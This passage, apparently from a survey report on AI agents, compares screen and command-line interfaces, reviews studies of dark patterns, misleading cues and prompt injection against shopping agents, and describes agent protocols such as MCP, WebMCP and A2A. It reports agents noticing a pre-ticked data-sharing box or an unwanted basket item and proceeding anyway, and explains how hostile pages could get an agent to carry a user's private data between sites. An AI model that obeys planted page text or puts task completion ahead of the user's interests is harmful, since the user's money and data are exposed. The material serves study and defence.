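Two other results support this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 24 points lower with commands than with the screen in the test by Zhou and colleagues, but only six points lower in the one by Wei and colleagues, where it could write a script if a command was missing. The two tests used different selections of tasks from the same collection. Wu and colleagues also tested CLI-Anything, and DeepSeek succeeded on 17.4% of their tasks with it. They traced 98.7% of DeepSeek's failures to missing commands. Much of the command line's apparent weakness in these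 studies therefore reflects gaps in one project's commands.

Aggarwal and Welleck removed this problem by connecting the screen and the API to the same operations. The scores then differed by at most four points on each of four tasks, and were higher with the screen on two. A model that sees and clicks well seems to lose little accuracy by using a screen. However, the researchers built these screens for an agent, so the result may not apply to ordinary websites with hidden menus and moving pop-ups.

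### The choice of tasks

Gu and colleagues found that the best command-line agent and the best screen agent they tested scored within three points of each other on the standard phone tasks. They then wrote 45 kinds of task that they expected to be poorly suited to a phone's screen. One is to find the three largest expense categories this month. Another is to answer "did anyone text me during my meetings yesterday?", which requires information from two apps. No screen agent completed more than about 11% of the tasks that span several apps, while the command-line agents completed between 26% and 48%.

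These tasks show that commands work far better for some ordinary requests, but they don't measure how common such requests are. The standard set is biased in the other direction because its designers wrote its tasks around the screen. Thirteen of its 116 tasks, including copying details from a photographed receipt, could not be done with commands.

Some of the gap probably comes from the models, which also differed. The command-line agents ran on large general models such as Claude Opus 4.7, while the screen agents ran on much smaller open models, two of them trained specifically for phones.

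Desktop tasks show a similar split. Zhou and colleagues describe a task that involves drawing a four-page diagram of labelled boxes. Every command-line agent completed it, but all the screen agents ran out of steps partway through. The results were reversed for a task in the audio editor Audacity, which involved adding four chapter labels to a recording. All the screen agents managed this with a few clicks and some typing, but the available commands couldn't reliably create the labels.

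Sometimes the screen doesn't show what the agent needs. Reflex's *Computer use is 45x more expensive than structured APIs* describes an agent that had to deal with four pending reviews in an admin panel. It found one and moved on, because the other three were further down the page and nothing prompted it to scroll. An agent using the API received the full list. The screen agent succeeded once it had a 14-step walkthrough. Reflex sells a product that generates such APIs, and this is one task on one panel.

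Walkthroughs don't help as much in general. Zhou and colleagues rewrote the instructions for 176 tasks to name the menus, buttons and order of steps. GPT-5.4's success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, although it finished about a fifth faster. So in most of these tasks, knowing the procedure wasn't the main difficulty. The agent still had to find the controls and carry out a long series of actions without losing track.

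### The scaffold changes too

Even the comparisons with a single model often changed something besides the interface. Wei and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a loop of screenshots and clicks with the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming. Zhou and colleagues also used programming scaffolds for their command-line agents. The scaffold may therefore explain part of the difference in their results.

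*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) shows how large that part can be. The study compared the ordinary command line with MCP, the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for services to offer their operations to agents. The task had six steps in an online code repository, from finding a reported problem to submitting a fix. The study used seven scaffolds and five models, though not in every combination.

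In 13 cases, the same model in the same scaffold completed the task through both interfaces. For each case, the researchers calculated

r = input tokens used with MCP ÷ input tokens used with the command line.

The values of r ranged from 0.43 to 29, with a median of 0.93. Across repeats of an identical run, the highest token count was typically about 1.5 times the lowest, and nine of the 13 values of r were within that factor of 1. The results therefore don't show which interface uses fewer tokens. Success rates were the same, with three failures in 19 runs for each interface.

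The scaffold had a much clearer effect. The median number of input tokens per completed run ranged from about 14,700 to 289,000 across scaffolds, a factor of 20. Part of the reason may be how a scaffold handles the list of available operations. Four scaffolds sent all 44 descriptions from the MCP server with every request, while a fifth sent a short list and looked up the rest when needed, and its runs used about a third as many tokens. But only one scaffold worked this way, and it differed from the others in other ways too. The study also tested only one task, and the researchers ran most configurations with commercially hosted models only once.

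They also found that agents don't always use the interface they are given. In a preliminary experiment with MCP tools attached, the agent used only those tools in six of 21 runs. Telling it to use them made little difference. Removing the credentials that made the other routes possible worked better. Zhou and colleagues relied on written instructions to keep their agents to one interface in their comparison, so if some agents broke the rule, the results mix the two interfaces to an unknown degree.

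### Letting the model choose

Many agents can use several interfaces at once. In *Hybrid Computer Use*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models code, the accessibility tree and the screen, and let them choose among the three. They then tested GPT-5.4 on the original OSWorld tasks with one part removed at a time.

| Interface | Score | Steps per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, accessibility tree and screen | 65.6% | 28.6 | $2.52 |
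| Without the screen | 66.1% | 32.2 | $2.45 |
| Without the accessibility tree | 62.8% | 33.3 | $2.82 |
| Without the written guide to the tools | 64.0% | 33.5 | $2.57 |
| CUA Driver, an earlier interface with all three | 62.3% | 40.7 | $5.65 |

Removing the screen did not measurably change the score, but the agent needed more steps. Removing the accessibility tree lowered the score by almost three points. The largest difference in cost was between two interfaces that offered the same three kinds of access. With CUA Driver, the agent had to check the effect of an action separately, while the new interface let it carry out several actions in one call and reported what had changed. Every action therefore included the observability that Wu and colleagues found missing in QGIS.

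The best interface also depends on the model. When operating the desktop, GPT-5.4 used the accessibility tree for 80% of its calls, while Claude Opus 5.5 used screenshots and the mouse for 94%. Both scored about three points higher than with CUA Driver. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest starting score of the four models tested and gained the most, 13 points. Opus 5.5 had the highest starting score and gained the least. This fits the idea that strong models depend less on the interface, but Grok 4.7 started almost as high as Opus 5.5 and gained seven points.

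### Whether the gap is closing

Aggarwal and Welleck argue that screen agents lagged far behind agents with specialised APIs two years ago, but that the strongest agents now do about equally well with either screens or APIs. Their experiment supports the claim about current agents, but it can't show a trend because it gives only one pair of scores for each task.

As evidence of the trend, they cite their earlier work *Programming with Pixels* (2026), where the gap between agents limited to the screen and agents with some API access narrowed from one generation of Claude models to the next. They also cite ApprenticeBench (2026), from the company NeoCognition, where by their account the strongest agents did at least as well through the screen as through APIs.

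The results by Wei and colleagues are consistent with this, since their screen agent was already ahead. In such cases, though, the gap isn't "closing", because the API had no lead. The evidence suggests that strong models no longer do much worse in general when they use a screen, but on particular tasks one interface still works much better than the other. For example, clicking well doesn't help an agent that can't see three of the four reviews.

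The difference in time is clearer. In the test by Wei and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an average of 622 seconds per task using the screen and 141 using commands. All three models that Zhou and colleagues tested on both interfaces were also slower using the screen, though by smaller margins. GPT-5.4, for example, took 456 seconds using the screen and 254 using commands.

These averages include failed attempts, and an agent that lacks the right command may give up early. A fairer measure is

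time per completed task = average time per attempt ÷ success rate.

Dividing time by success rate for Sonnet 4.6 in the test by Wei and colleagues gives 622 ÷ 0.730 = 852 seconds by screen and 141 ÷ 0.672 = 210 seconds by command, so commands were still about four times as fast. For GPT-5.4 in the test by Zhou and colleagues, the same calculation gives 455.8 ÷ 0.591 = 771 seconds by screen and 254.4 ÷ 0.243 = 1,047 seconds by command. The screen was faster in that test because so many of the command-line attempts failed, so commands save time only if they cover the task.

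The evidence on cost is weaker. The 45-fold difference in Reflex's title comes from the company's own test. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 cost $2.82 per task with code plus the screen and $2.45 with code plus the accessibility tree, a difference of about 15%. Interface design may matter less for newer models. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra made 30% fewer tool calls with the new interface than with CUA Driver and scored 3.6 points higher on partial credit, but it cost about $10 per task with either.

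## Page design that persuades or misleads agents

The tests described so far mostly measured whether an agent could operate an interface. A shop's designers also want to influence what visitors buy, because the shop earns more when someone chooses more expensive shoes or adds insurance. They use cues, which are page features meant to direct a person's attention or choice. Cues include a product's position in a list, a "bestseller" badge, a default such as a pre-ticked box, a countdown, a pop-up and the label on a button.

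Much of the page design that influences agents is ordinary persuasion, such as an honest advertisement. A dark pattern is a design that steers users against their own interest, for example by slipping an extra item into the basket. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) count a design as a dark pattern only if it is deceptive, intentional and part of the interface, which excludes menus that are merely clumsy. Prompt injection is text that an agent mistakes for an instruction. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish dark patterns from prompt injection because dark patterns also work through layout, visual emphasis and the order of steps.

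An agent should never obey an instruction hidden in a product description, since the seller has no authority over the agent. A claim like "50,000 sold" is harder to handle, because it may be true and a sensible shopper might give it some weight.

### Position, badges and price

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four, and told an agent to buy one. They generated 500 displays for each of eight kinds of product, from staplers to washing machines. They shuffled the positions in each display, so a product's position carried no information about its quality. They also assigned badges at random and slightly changed the prices, ratings and review counts.

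They then fitted a statistical model in which each product j has a score

V_j = position + badges + b × ln(price) + c × rating + d × ln(number of reviews) + the product's own appeal,

and the agent picks it with probability

P(j) = exp(V_j) ÷ [exp(V_1) + … + exp(V_8)].

Because the score includes price, the effect of any cue can be expressed as an equivalent change in price. A cue that adds a to the score offsets a price exp(a ÷ |b|) times as high. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" badge adds 1.060 and b is −1.623, so the badge offsets a price exp(1.060 ÷ 1.623) = 1.92 times as high, a 92% increase. The table applies the same conversion to the other estimates.

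| Change to a product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from bottom row to top row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| Gains the "Overall Pick" badge | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Gains 0.1 stars in its rating | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Doubles its number of reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| Gains a "Sponsored" tag | −8% | −14% | −11% |

GPT-4.1 favoured the left column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right two. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the favoured row changed from the bottom to the top. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

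The badge results are harder to call biases, because a buyer who knows nothing else about a product might reasonably trust the platform's endorsement and discount an advertisement. On real sites, the order of products often reflects relevance, so even the preference for the top row may be a sensible habit that fails when researchers shuffle the products.

Allouah and colleagues did not test people. Studies from 2026 disagree about how strong the position effect is. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which also converts cues into prices, reports that models strongly favour early items and respond to marketing cues differently from people. It warns that a model may accept a large premium for a cue simply because it is insensitive to price. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), by contrast, most models showed little position bias when choosing independently,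 and people showed more.

Claims of popularity had a larger effect than position in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026). In two of its tests, position changed Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by only one or two points. Phrases such as "Sold 50k+ units" lowered accuracy on shopping tasks by 18.5 to 24.5 points, depending on the model.

### The first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market built by Microsoft, in which customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay for the offer they accept. The agents do all of this through an API, so no page layout can influence them. The order of the search results had little effect on the stronger models, but the order in which offers arrived had a large effect. Agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market,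 and almost never accepted the third.

A customer loses nothing when an agent takes the first of several equal offers, so these rates don't measure a loss. A second experiment suggests that haste can reduce a customer's gain, which the researchers measured as the value of getting everything requested minus the price paid. When they gave the agents 100 search results instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. They suspect that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted early offers from them, but they did not test this explanation separately.

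*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that early offers still influenced agents. In its simulated trading, the first offer affected even traders on the opposite side, who had no need to match it.

Training can reduce the effect. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller agent that pursued one buyer because that buyer's opening offer, $10.50, was slightly higher than the others. The agent never learned that another buyer could pay $40.11. After reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, the agent spent its first three turns testing all three buyers. In the example runs, it captured 84.7% of the available gain, up from 1.5% before training.

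### Dark patterns tested on agents and people

*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) uses code to add dark patterns to the live pages of 55 consumer sites as a browser loads them. Five agents and 29 people attempted tasks drawn from a set of 313, and 25 of the people thought the patterns were part of the original sites. The people avoided 67.5% of the patterns, and the agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%. There was no statistically detectable difference, but a sample of 29 young, well-educated people is not enough to establish that agents and people are equally susceptible.

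*DECEPTICON* tests agents against dark patterns in 600 tasks on generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. The six agents fell for 60% to 79% of the patterns on the generated sites and 55% to 71% on the copies, compared with 31% and 33% for the 200 human participants. When Cuvin and colleagues removed the patterns from the generated sites, the agents completed nearly every task, so the sites themselves weren't too difficult.

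People fell for about a third of the patterns in both studies, but agents fell for a far larger share in *DECEPTICON* than in *SusBench*. GPT-5 fell for 71% in *DECEPTICON* and 32% in *SusBench*, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 76% and 36%. Since the models were the same, the difference must come mainly from the scaffolds and the tasks. *SusBench* ran both models in Browser Use, an open-source scaffold, and *DECEPTICON* ran them in a simpler one. The least susceptible agent in *DECEPTICON* also used Browser Use, but with a different model.

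Cuvin and colleagues also let an agent attempt each generated task once and used the result to make the pattern more effective. This may have made the patterns harder for agents than for people, but it can't explain the gap on the copies of real sites.

The studies differ most on false signs of popularity. Agents avoided these about 93% of the time in *SusBench*, but in *DECEPTICON* such signs misled them 60% to 94% of the time. In Guo and colleagues' example, the popularity claim appears beside a free trial that the user never requested. *DECEPTICON* includes tasks such as buying "the best" air fryer, where the agent has to decide what "best" means and a seller's claims seem relevant. A vague instruction probably gives such claims more influence.

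The table shows how often people and agents avoided some of the patterns in *SusBench*. Three of the agents used Browser Use, which reads both the screenshot and the page's code, and two used only screenshots.

| Pattern | People | Screenshot and code | Screenshot only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt-inducing wording | 85% | 88–94% | 83–97% |
| Pop-up advertisement | 86% | 93–100% | 66% |
| Advertisement disguised as a normal button | 60% | 45–69% | 84% |
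| Confusing wording, such as double negatives | 47% | 43–52% | 34–44% |
| Preselected option | 44% | 13–37% | 19–24% |
| Hidden information | 18% | 8–9% | 9–15% |

With so few people and tasks per pattern, no difference between people and an agent on a single pattern was statistically significant. The low figures for hidden information also reflect a strict test, which counted a failure whenever the user didn't click on a line such as "See extra fee of the product".

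### Noticing a trick and acting on it

To examine why agents fail, Tang and colleagues gave six agents 16 mock websites, each with one dark pattern, and read the agents' recorded reasoning. No agent recognised more than six of the manipulations, although every agent avoided some, including shaming and false urgency. Agents often avoided a trick only because they took the first reasonably priced item.

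Agents did not always avoid a problem they had recognised. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both noticed a ticked box that shared the user's data and left it ticked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also noticed an extra item in the basket and paid for it anyway. Tang and colleagues think that agents put finishing the task ahead of protecting the user. The agents' recorded reasoning is imperfect evidence for this, because the reasons an agent states may not be what caused its action.

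The 22 people in the study failed on many of the same designs as the agents. Working alone, only a third of them unticked the box, but 70% dealt with the extra item. The researchers attributed the failures to untick the box mostly to habit and haste. Two commercial agents, Operator and Anthropic's computer-use agent, paused at the ticked box and asked the user, which helps only if the user notices the trick.

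### Cues that only some readers see

In one *SusBench* task, a pop-up on the UPS site had a close button that was hard to see. People and the screenshot agents struggled with it, but Browser Use found the button in the page's code and drew a box around it. The same method failed on the Starbucks site, where a false checkout button had the word "Advertisement" above it. The screenshot agents saw the button and the word together, but Browser Use drew its box around only the button, which may have misled the model.

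*Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) argues that banners and pop-ups made for human eyes lose their effect when agents read the page's code. Advertisers could respond by moving the persuasion into the code. They could use ARIA labels, for example, which are descriptions that developers attach to controls for screen readers and which become part of the accessibility tree. Roselli (2025), in *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its Atlas browser uses these labels to interpret a page. A site could therefore give an agent a different description of a button from the one a sighted customer sees.

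Zecchini (2026), in *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix*, describes a test in which MERJ, a consultancy, deliberately gave two buttons misleading ARIA labels. Zecchini treats MERJ's observations as specific to the versions tested, since a scenario that failed one month might pass a few months later. A site that used false labels against agents would also mislead blind customers who use screen readers.

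### Text that an agent mistakes for an instruction

Older software had a weakness similar to prompt injection. If a program combined its own commands and a customer's entries into one string, the database could run part of an entry as a command. Programmers solved this by sending the entries separately from the commands. A language model has no equally firm separation, because it receives the user's request and the page's contents as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark the page's text as data and train the model to prioritize the user's request, but the model may still follow instructions on the page.

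*Magentic Marketplace* compares false instructions with ordinary sales tactics. The researchers wrote restaurant and contractor descriptions that contained false awards, invented reviews, alarming claims about competitors or text imitating system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of them. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the more forceful false instructions. GPT-4o and two smaller open models often sent every payment to the dishonest business when its description included false instructions. False awards and reviews also increased the two open models' payments to that business.

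### Why browser security fits agents badly

Browsers protect users from hostile sites mainly through the same-origin policy, which prevents code from one origin from reading another origin's data. An origin is a combination of protocol, domain name and port. If a customer has her email open in one tab and a shoe shop in another, the shop's code can't read her messages, even though her browser is logged in to both.

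The same-origin policy restricts the code within pages, but an agent that controls the browser works from outside them, as the user does. It can read a message in the inbox, keep the text in its context and type it into a form on a shop's site. The browser treats this as ordinary typing. A hostile page therefore doesn't need access to the inbox if it can get the agent to fetch the information.

People can carry information between tabs the same way, but someone buying shoes would probably wonder why the shop wanted her bank statement. Browser security has relied on this suspicion without having to enforce it, which makes the suspicion a latent constraint in Surden's sense. An agent that mistakes the shop's request for part of its task removes that protection without breaking the policy.

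Developers can restore part of the boundary by running the agent in a browser without the user's logins, or by limiting each task to certain sites. This works for comparing shoe prices, but not for the expense claim in *OSWorld 2.0*, which requires access to both the inbox and the bank account. To make such a task safe, someone has to specify which information may go to which site. Browsers have so far left that decision to the user.

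### Whether more capable agents resist better

Cuvin and colleagues conclude that greater capability makes agents more vulnerable to dark patterns. They tested four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-VL, and the share of patterns that worked rose from 38.5% with the smallest to 73.7% with the largest. When they let Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for up to 16,384 tokens instead of 256, the share rose from 37.6% to 71.2%. With OpenAI's o3, more reasoning made no clear difference.

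Part of this rise probably reflects weak agents that never got far enough to be deceived, for example because they never reached the checkout where a hidden fee appears. The smallest Qwen model completed only 11.7% of the tasks, and the pattern worked in 38.5% of its runs, so at least 49.8% of its runs ended with neither result. For Gemini with little reasoning, the same calculation gives at least 46%. Among the stronger models in the same scaffold, GPT-5 was somewhat less susceptible than the older GPT-4o, at 71% compared with 79%.

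Longer reasoning can still harm an agent's decisions. In the air fryer task, a pop-up urged the agent to buy one fryer before it disappeared. With 256 reasoning tokens, Gemini dismissed this as "classic marketing" and bought a different fryer. With 16,384, it also closed the pop-up, but later treated it as a possible sign of quality and bought the advertised fryer.

Warnings help only partly. Describing dark patterns to four agents in advance raised their average success rate from 23.4% to 42.6%, and having a second model point out the deceptive element raised it to 58.3%. The agents still failed often after such a warning, sometimes because they treated the deceptive step as necessary.

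The studies suggest that better models are learning to reject text that imitates an instruction, but still struggle to recognise false but plausible sales claims. Spotting a fake instruction requires knowing who is entitled to give one, whereas checking a sales claim requires evidence from outside the page, which even a more capable model has to look for. Most of these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents.

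### What remains when the page is gone

A structured interface such as an API removes some tricks, including faint close buttons and pop-ups that cover content. But when Allouah and colleagues replaced their shop's page with a plain ranked list of product data, without images, the agents still favoured products in certain positions and those with the "Overall Pick" badge, and penalised those tagged "Sponsored". These effects therefore don't depend on how a model processes a page visually.

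Sellers also control what goes into the data. Allouah and colleagues had a second model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. The rewritten product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model was buying. Three quarters of the changes for individual products weren't statistically significant, but one phone cover's share rose by 23.6 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the buyer. They ran this experiment on the visual page, but the same description would also appear in a product feed.

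A web page can mislead an agent through its data even when every control works properly. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) tests an agent on the same task twice, once with a clean chart and once with a misleading one, while keeping the available actions and the scoring the same. This separates the chart's effect from that of deceptive controls.

Sellers can also influence agents through tool descriptions. When a service offers its functions directly to agents, as websites can with WebMCP, it writes the text that explains what each function does and when to use it. The scaffold passes this text to the model as guidance on how to act, so a biased description may have more influence than a banner. For instance, a shop could describe its most expensive delivery option as the standard one.

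The designers of a structured interface can also restrict what sellers do with it. They could require every offer to state its full price, including fees, in a single field. This would have removed the extra fee that people and agents most often missed in *SusBench*. Someone would have to check that the figure was correct, and the rule would not cover claims that sellers make in free text.

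## Interfaces and protocols built for agents

Designers can require a single full-price field most easily when they build an interface from scratch. An agent-native interface is designed with an agent as the expected user. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* says that such an interface must give the same result every time. That condition can't always be met literally, because a hotel may sell its last room between two identical requests. In practice, an agent needs the interface to behave consistently enough to plan around.

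An ordinary API and an agent-native interface both take structured input, and a hotel can offer both from one server. They differ mainly in who reads the descriptions of their functions, and when. An ordinary API is written for programmers. A programmer at a travel agency reads the hotel's documentation, learns that changing a booking requires a rate code, and writes code that supplies one, which customers may run months later. An agent may first see the hotel's functions halfway through a task, so each function needs an explanation attached to it. The explanation has to cover what the function changes and how it can fail, which a designer can often leave unstated for people. It also has to be short, because the agent reads it as tokens along with everything else.

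### The Agentic Web Interface

Lù and colleagues proposed the Agentic Web Interface (AWI) in June 2025 and set out six principles for it. An AWI should be standardised, so that an action works the same way on every site. It should be human-centric, which includes letting a person pause the agent and change the task midway. It should be safe against malicious agents and content. Its representations should be optimal, so that an agent comparing rooms could request small photographs instead of a 100-megabyte gallery. Finally, it should be efficient for the site's owner to host and friendly to the developers who maintain it.

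Lù and colleagues' point about permission is probably their most useful. An AWI could let an agent do more than the site's API allows but less than a person can do. APIs often lack ordinary actions such as sorting a list of products, while a logged-in person can see a stored card number or delete the account, which an agent buying shoes doesn't need to do. They suggest access control lists for agents, which specify what each kind of user may do. A password manager could fill in the card number without showing it to the agent, and the site could ask for a fingerprint to confirm that the owner is present. The shoe shop could then let an agent browse and fill the basket without letting it pay.

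Giving the agent the site's internal API instead can remove safeguards, because an agent with a broad-rights key may bypass the password prompts and two-factor checks that a person would meet on the page. Lù and colleagues deliberately built no prototype, so they support their case for AWIs with design arguments rather than test results.

### Changing a booking through MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the most widely used of the new protocols. Suppose a guest asks an agent to move a hotel booking by one day. The hotel runs an MCP server, and the agent's scaffold contains an MCP client. The client first asks the server for a list of its tools, which are the functions an agent can call. One entry in the hotel's answer might look like this:

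```json
{
  "name": "change_booking",
  "description": "Move a booking to new dates. The price may change. Does not cancel.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "booking_id": { "type": "string" },
      "check_in": { "type": "string", "description": "YYYY-MM-DD" },
      "check_out": { "type": "string", "description": "YYYY-MM-DD" }
    },
    "required": ["booking_id", "check_in", "check_out"]
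  }
}
```

The `inputSchema` part is the schema, which specifies what information the model should supply and in what form. The model picks the tool and fills in the booking number and dates, and the client sends the call. The server checks the request and returns a result, such as the new dates and price. If the model has put the departure before the arrival, the server can return an error that explains the problem in words, and the model can correct the dates and try again.

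The server can also request input before it finishes. If the new dates cost €40 more, the server returns a question, and the client shows it to the guest and repeats the call with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this feature to confirm the cost of a new project before creating it. Model Context Protocol's specification page *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. It doesn't require any particular way of involving the user, so some programs may request approval for every call and others for hardly any.

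The hotel can vary its list of tools according to the caller's permissions. It could show `change_booking` to the guest's agent and leave out the tool that deletes her account, which would put Lù and colleagues' middle range into practice. A tool can also carry labels describing its behaviour, but the specification requires clients to treat these labels as untrusted unless they come from a server the client trusts.

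Lù and colleagues objected in 2025 that MCP kept no record of where an agent was in a task. An agent that had received a list of shoes would have to request the whole list again to see it sorted by price. The July 2026 version went further and dropped sessions, so each request now carries everything the server needs to process it. For tasks with several steps, the server can return a handle, such as a basket number, which the model includes in later calls. This addresses much of the objection, but the model has to keep track of the handle, and agents sometimes lose details over long tasks.

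Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, in December 2025 (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*). In their July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), MCP's maintainers reported almost half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits for building MCP programs. Automated systems download these kits repeatedly, so the number of developers is far smaller. Tool calls by ChatGPT users in August were 98 times their January level, according to *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). That ratio doesn't show how many calls there were, but Honeycomb, which sells software monitoring, said in the July announcement that agents made nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service.

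### Functions offered by the page itself

WebMCP lets a web page offer functions to an agent in the browser, so the hotel doesn't need a separate server for agents. When the guest is logged in to the hotel's site and has her booking open, the page offers the agent `change_booking`, which can run the same code as the page's own form. The agent calls it with the new dates, and the guest sees them change on the page. The call takes place within her session, so she doesn't have to give the agent a separate login.

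WebMCP suits an agent working alongside its user. The DropTimes' *Google Details WebMCP Origin Trial for Chrome 149 With DevTools Support* notes that calls require an open tab or an embedded browser view, and that WebMCP doesn't support browsers running without a visible window. An agent that changes bookings overnight on a company's server would need MCP or another method.

WebMCP was still experimental in late 2026. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft specification, *WebMCP*, states that it is neither a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard nor on the way to becoming one. Google opened a public trial in Chrome 149, and Microsoft's *WebMCP* page lists a trial that expires on 17 November 2026. Tiwari (2026) reports in *WebMCP in 2026* that the makers of Firefox and Safari had not committed to WebMCP as of August.

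The minutes of a 20 August meeting, W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), record that W3C's architecture, privacy and security groups had not yet delivered their reviews of WebMCP. Dominic Farolino of Google said that people new to WebMCP confused it with other features and worried about the same-origin policy and the mixing of data across tabs. The WebML community group was working with W3C's threat-modelling specialists to separate the risks of WebMCP from those of MCP.

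### VOIX, a tested prototype

*Building the Web for Agents* (Schultze, Schoenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes VOIX, a similar idea that researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt tested. VOIX adds two elements to a page's code. A "tool" element declares an action, and a "context" element gives the agent information about the current state, such as the user's list of unfinished tasks. The browser sends the user's request straight to the model without passing it to the site. The model receives only what the site has declared, and the user can switch off parts of that.

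Sixteen people with varying web development experience formed six teams and spent three days building applications with VOIX. All six teams finished a working application, including a graphic design program and a fitness planner. The participants gave VOIX an average usability score of 72.34 out of 100, slightly above the usual average of 68. The teams built new applications after a workshop, with the researchers on hand to help, so these results don't show how hard it would be to add VOIX to an existing system, such as a hotel's ten-year-old booking system.

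Schultze and colleagues also timed VOIX on 11 tasks against two agents that operate ordinary web pages. One was Comet, a commercial browser from Perplexity, and the other ran the small model GPT-5-mini in BrowserGym, a research scaffold. The table gives the times in seconds for four of the tasks.

| Task | VOIX | Comet | BrowserGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate a triangle by 90° | 1.1 | 89.1 | Failed |
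| Create a week's training plan | 14.4 | 229.5 | 1,271.0 |
| Start the first day of the plan | 1.1 | Failed | 26.3 |
| Report on tasks in progress | 1.3 | 4.4 | 6.9 |

On the ten tasks Comet completed, it took between 3 and 80 times as long as VOIX, with a median of about 14. This is close to a best case for VOIX, because it could do these tasks in a single step using functions that the teams had built. Newer screen agents may also be faster than the ones tested in 2025.

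The participants learned the two elements quickly but had more trouble deciding which functions to offer. A function that copies a single click is easy to maintain but saves little time. One that creates a whole training plan is fast but doesn't help a user who wants something the developer didn't foresee. Developers may also add a button to the page and forget to add the matching function. Missing commands caused most of the command-line failures that Zhou and colleagues examined, so missing functions could become a serious problem on sites that change often.

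### Returning a screen to the person

Some choices are easier to make by looking. If three rooms are free on the guest's new dates, an agent can describe them, but she may prefer to see the photographs. MCP Apps, an extension of MCP, lets the hotel's server display a small interactive screen inside the guest's conversation with the agent. She clicks on a room there, and the agent continues with the booking.

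*MCP Apps* (Salomon, Yosef and Chafik, 2025) specifies that the server declares each screen in advance and links it to a tool, so the program running the agent knows which screen a tool may open before calling it. Google's A2UI, described in *The Web Is Growing a Second Interface* (Salkever, 2026), is stricter. An agent assembles the screen from a fixed catalogue of components and can't send executable code.

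MCP Apps became the first official extension of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2026. MCP maintainers at OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the proposal with the creators of an earlier project, MCP-UI. Use of MCP Apps is hard to estimate because the download figures cover MCP as a whole.

### Agents that deal with other agents

The hotel may prefer to have its own agent handle the change. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, is a protocol for this kind of delegation. The hotel publishes an agent card at a fixed web address, listing what its agent can do, how to reach it and how to log in. The guest's agent reads the card and sends a message asking to move the booking.

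The hotel's agent can then open a task, which passes through named states. The task might go from "submitted" to "working" and then stop at "input required" because the later date needs a deposit. Another state means that the task needs further authorisation. When the hotel's agent finishes, it marks the task "completed" and returns the new confirmation to the guest's agent.

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque. The guest's agent sees the card, the task and its states, but not the hotel agent's model, memory, tools or plan. Her scaffold can record every call with MCP, because her agent chooses each function, but with A2A her record contains the request and the outcome, while the hotel holds the record of what happened in between.

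More than 150 organisations support A2A, which moved to the same foundation as MCP in August 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Support can mean little more than a public endorsement, but the foundation also gives examples of systems in use. Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, its operating system's assistant, and the agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is integrating with Huawei and other phone makers so that the phone makers' assistants can start messages and calls.

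The designs differ in what they still expect of a person.

| Design | Who runs it | Assumption removed | Assumption kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | The service runs the server, and the agent's scaffold runs the client | The user looks at a page, or a programmer has read the manual | A person can supply missing details and refuse a call |
| WebMCP | The website supplies the functions, and the browser passes them to the agent | The user finds and operates the controls | A person has the page open and is usually logged in |
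| MCP Apps | The service supplies the screen, and the agent's program displays it | The customer visits the service's own site | A person looks at the options and chooses |
| A2A | Each side runs its own agent | The customer knows which steps to take | Someone can answer questions and authorise access |

### Separate channels for agents

An interface built for agents doesn't necessarily help a site tell them apart from people. When an agent calls a WebMCP function, the hotel's server may receive the same request from the same logged-in browser as when the guest clicks the button herself. At the August meeting, Yoav Weiss pointed out that developers would want to know which agents their visitors use, and suggested something like the line of text that browsers send to identify themselves to sites.

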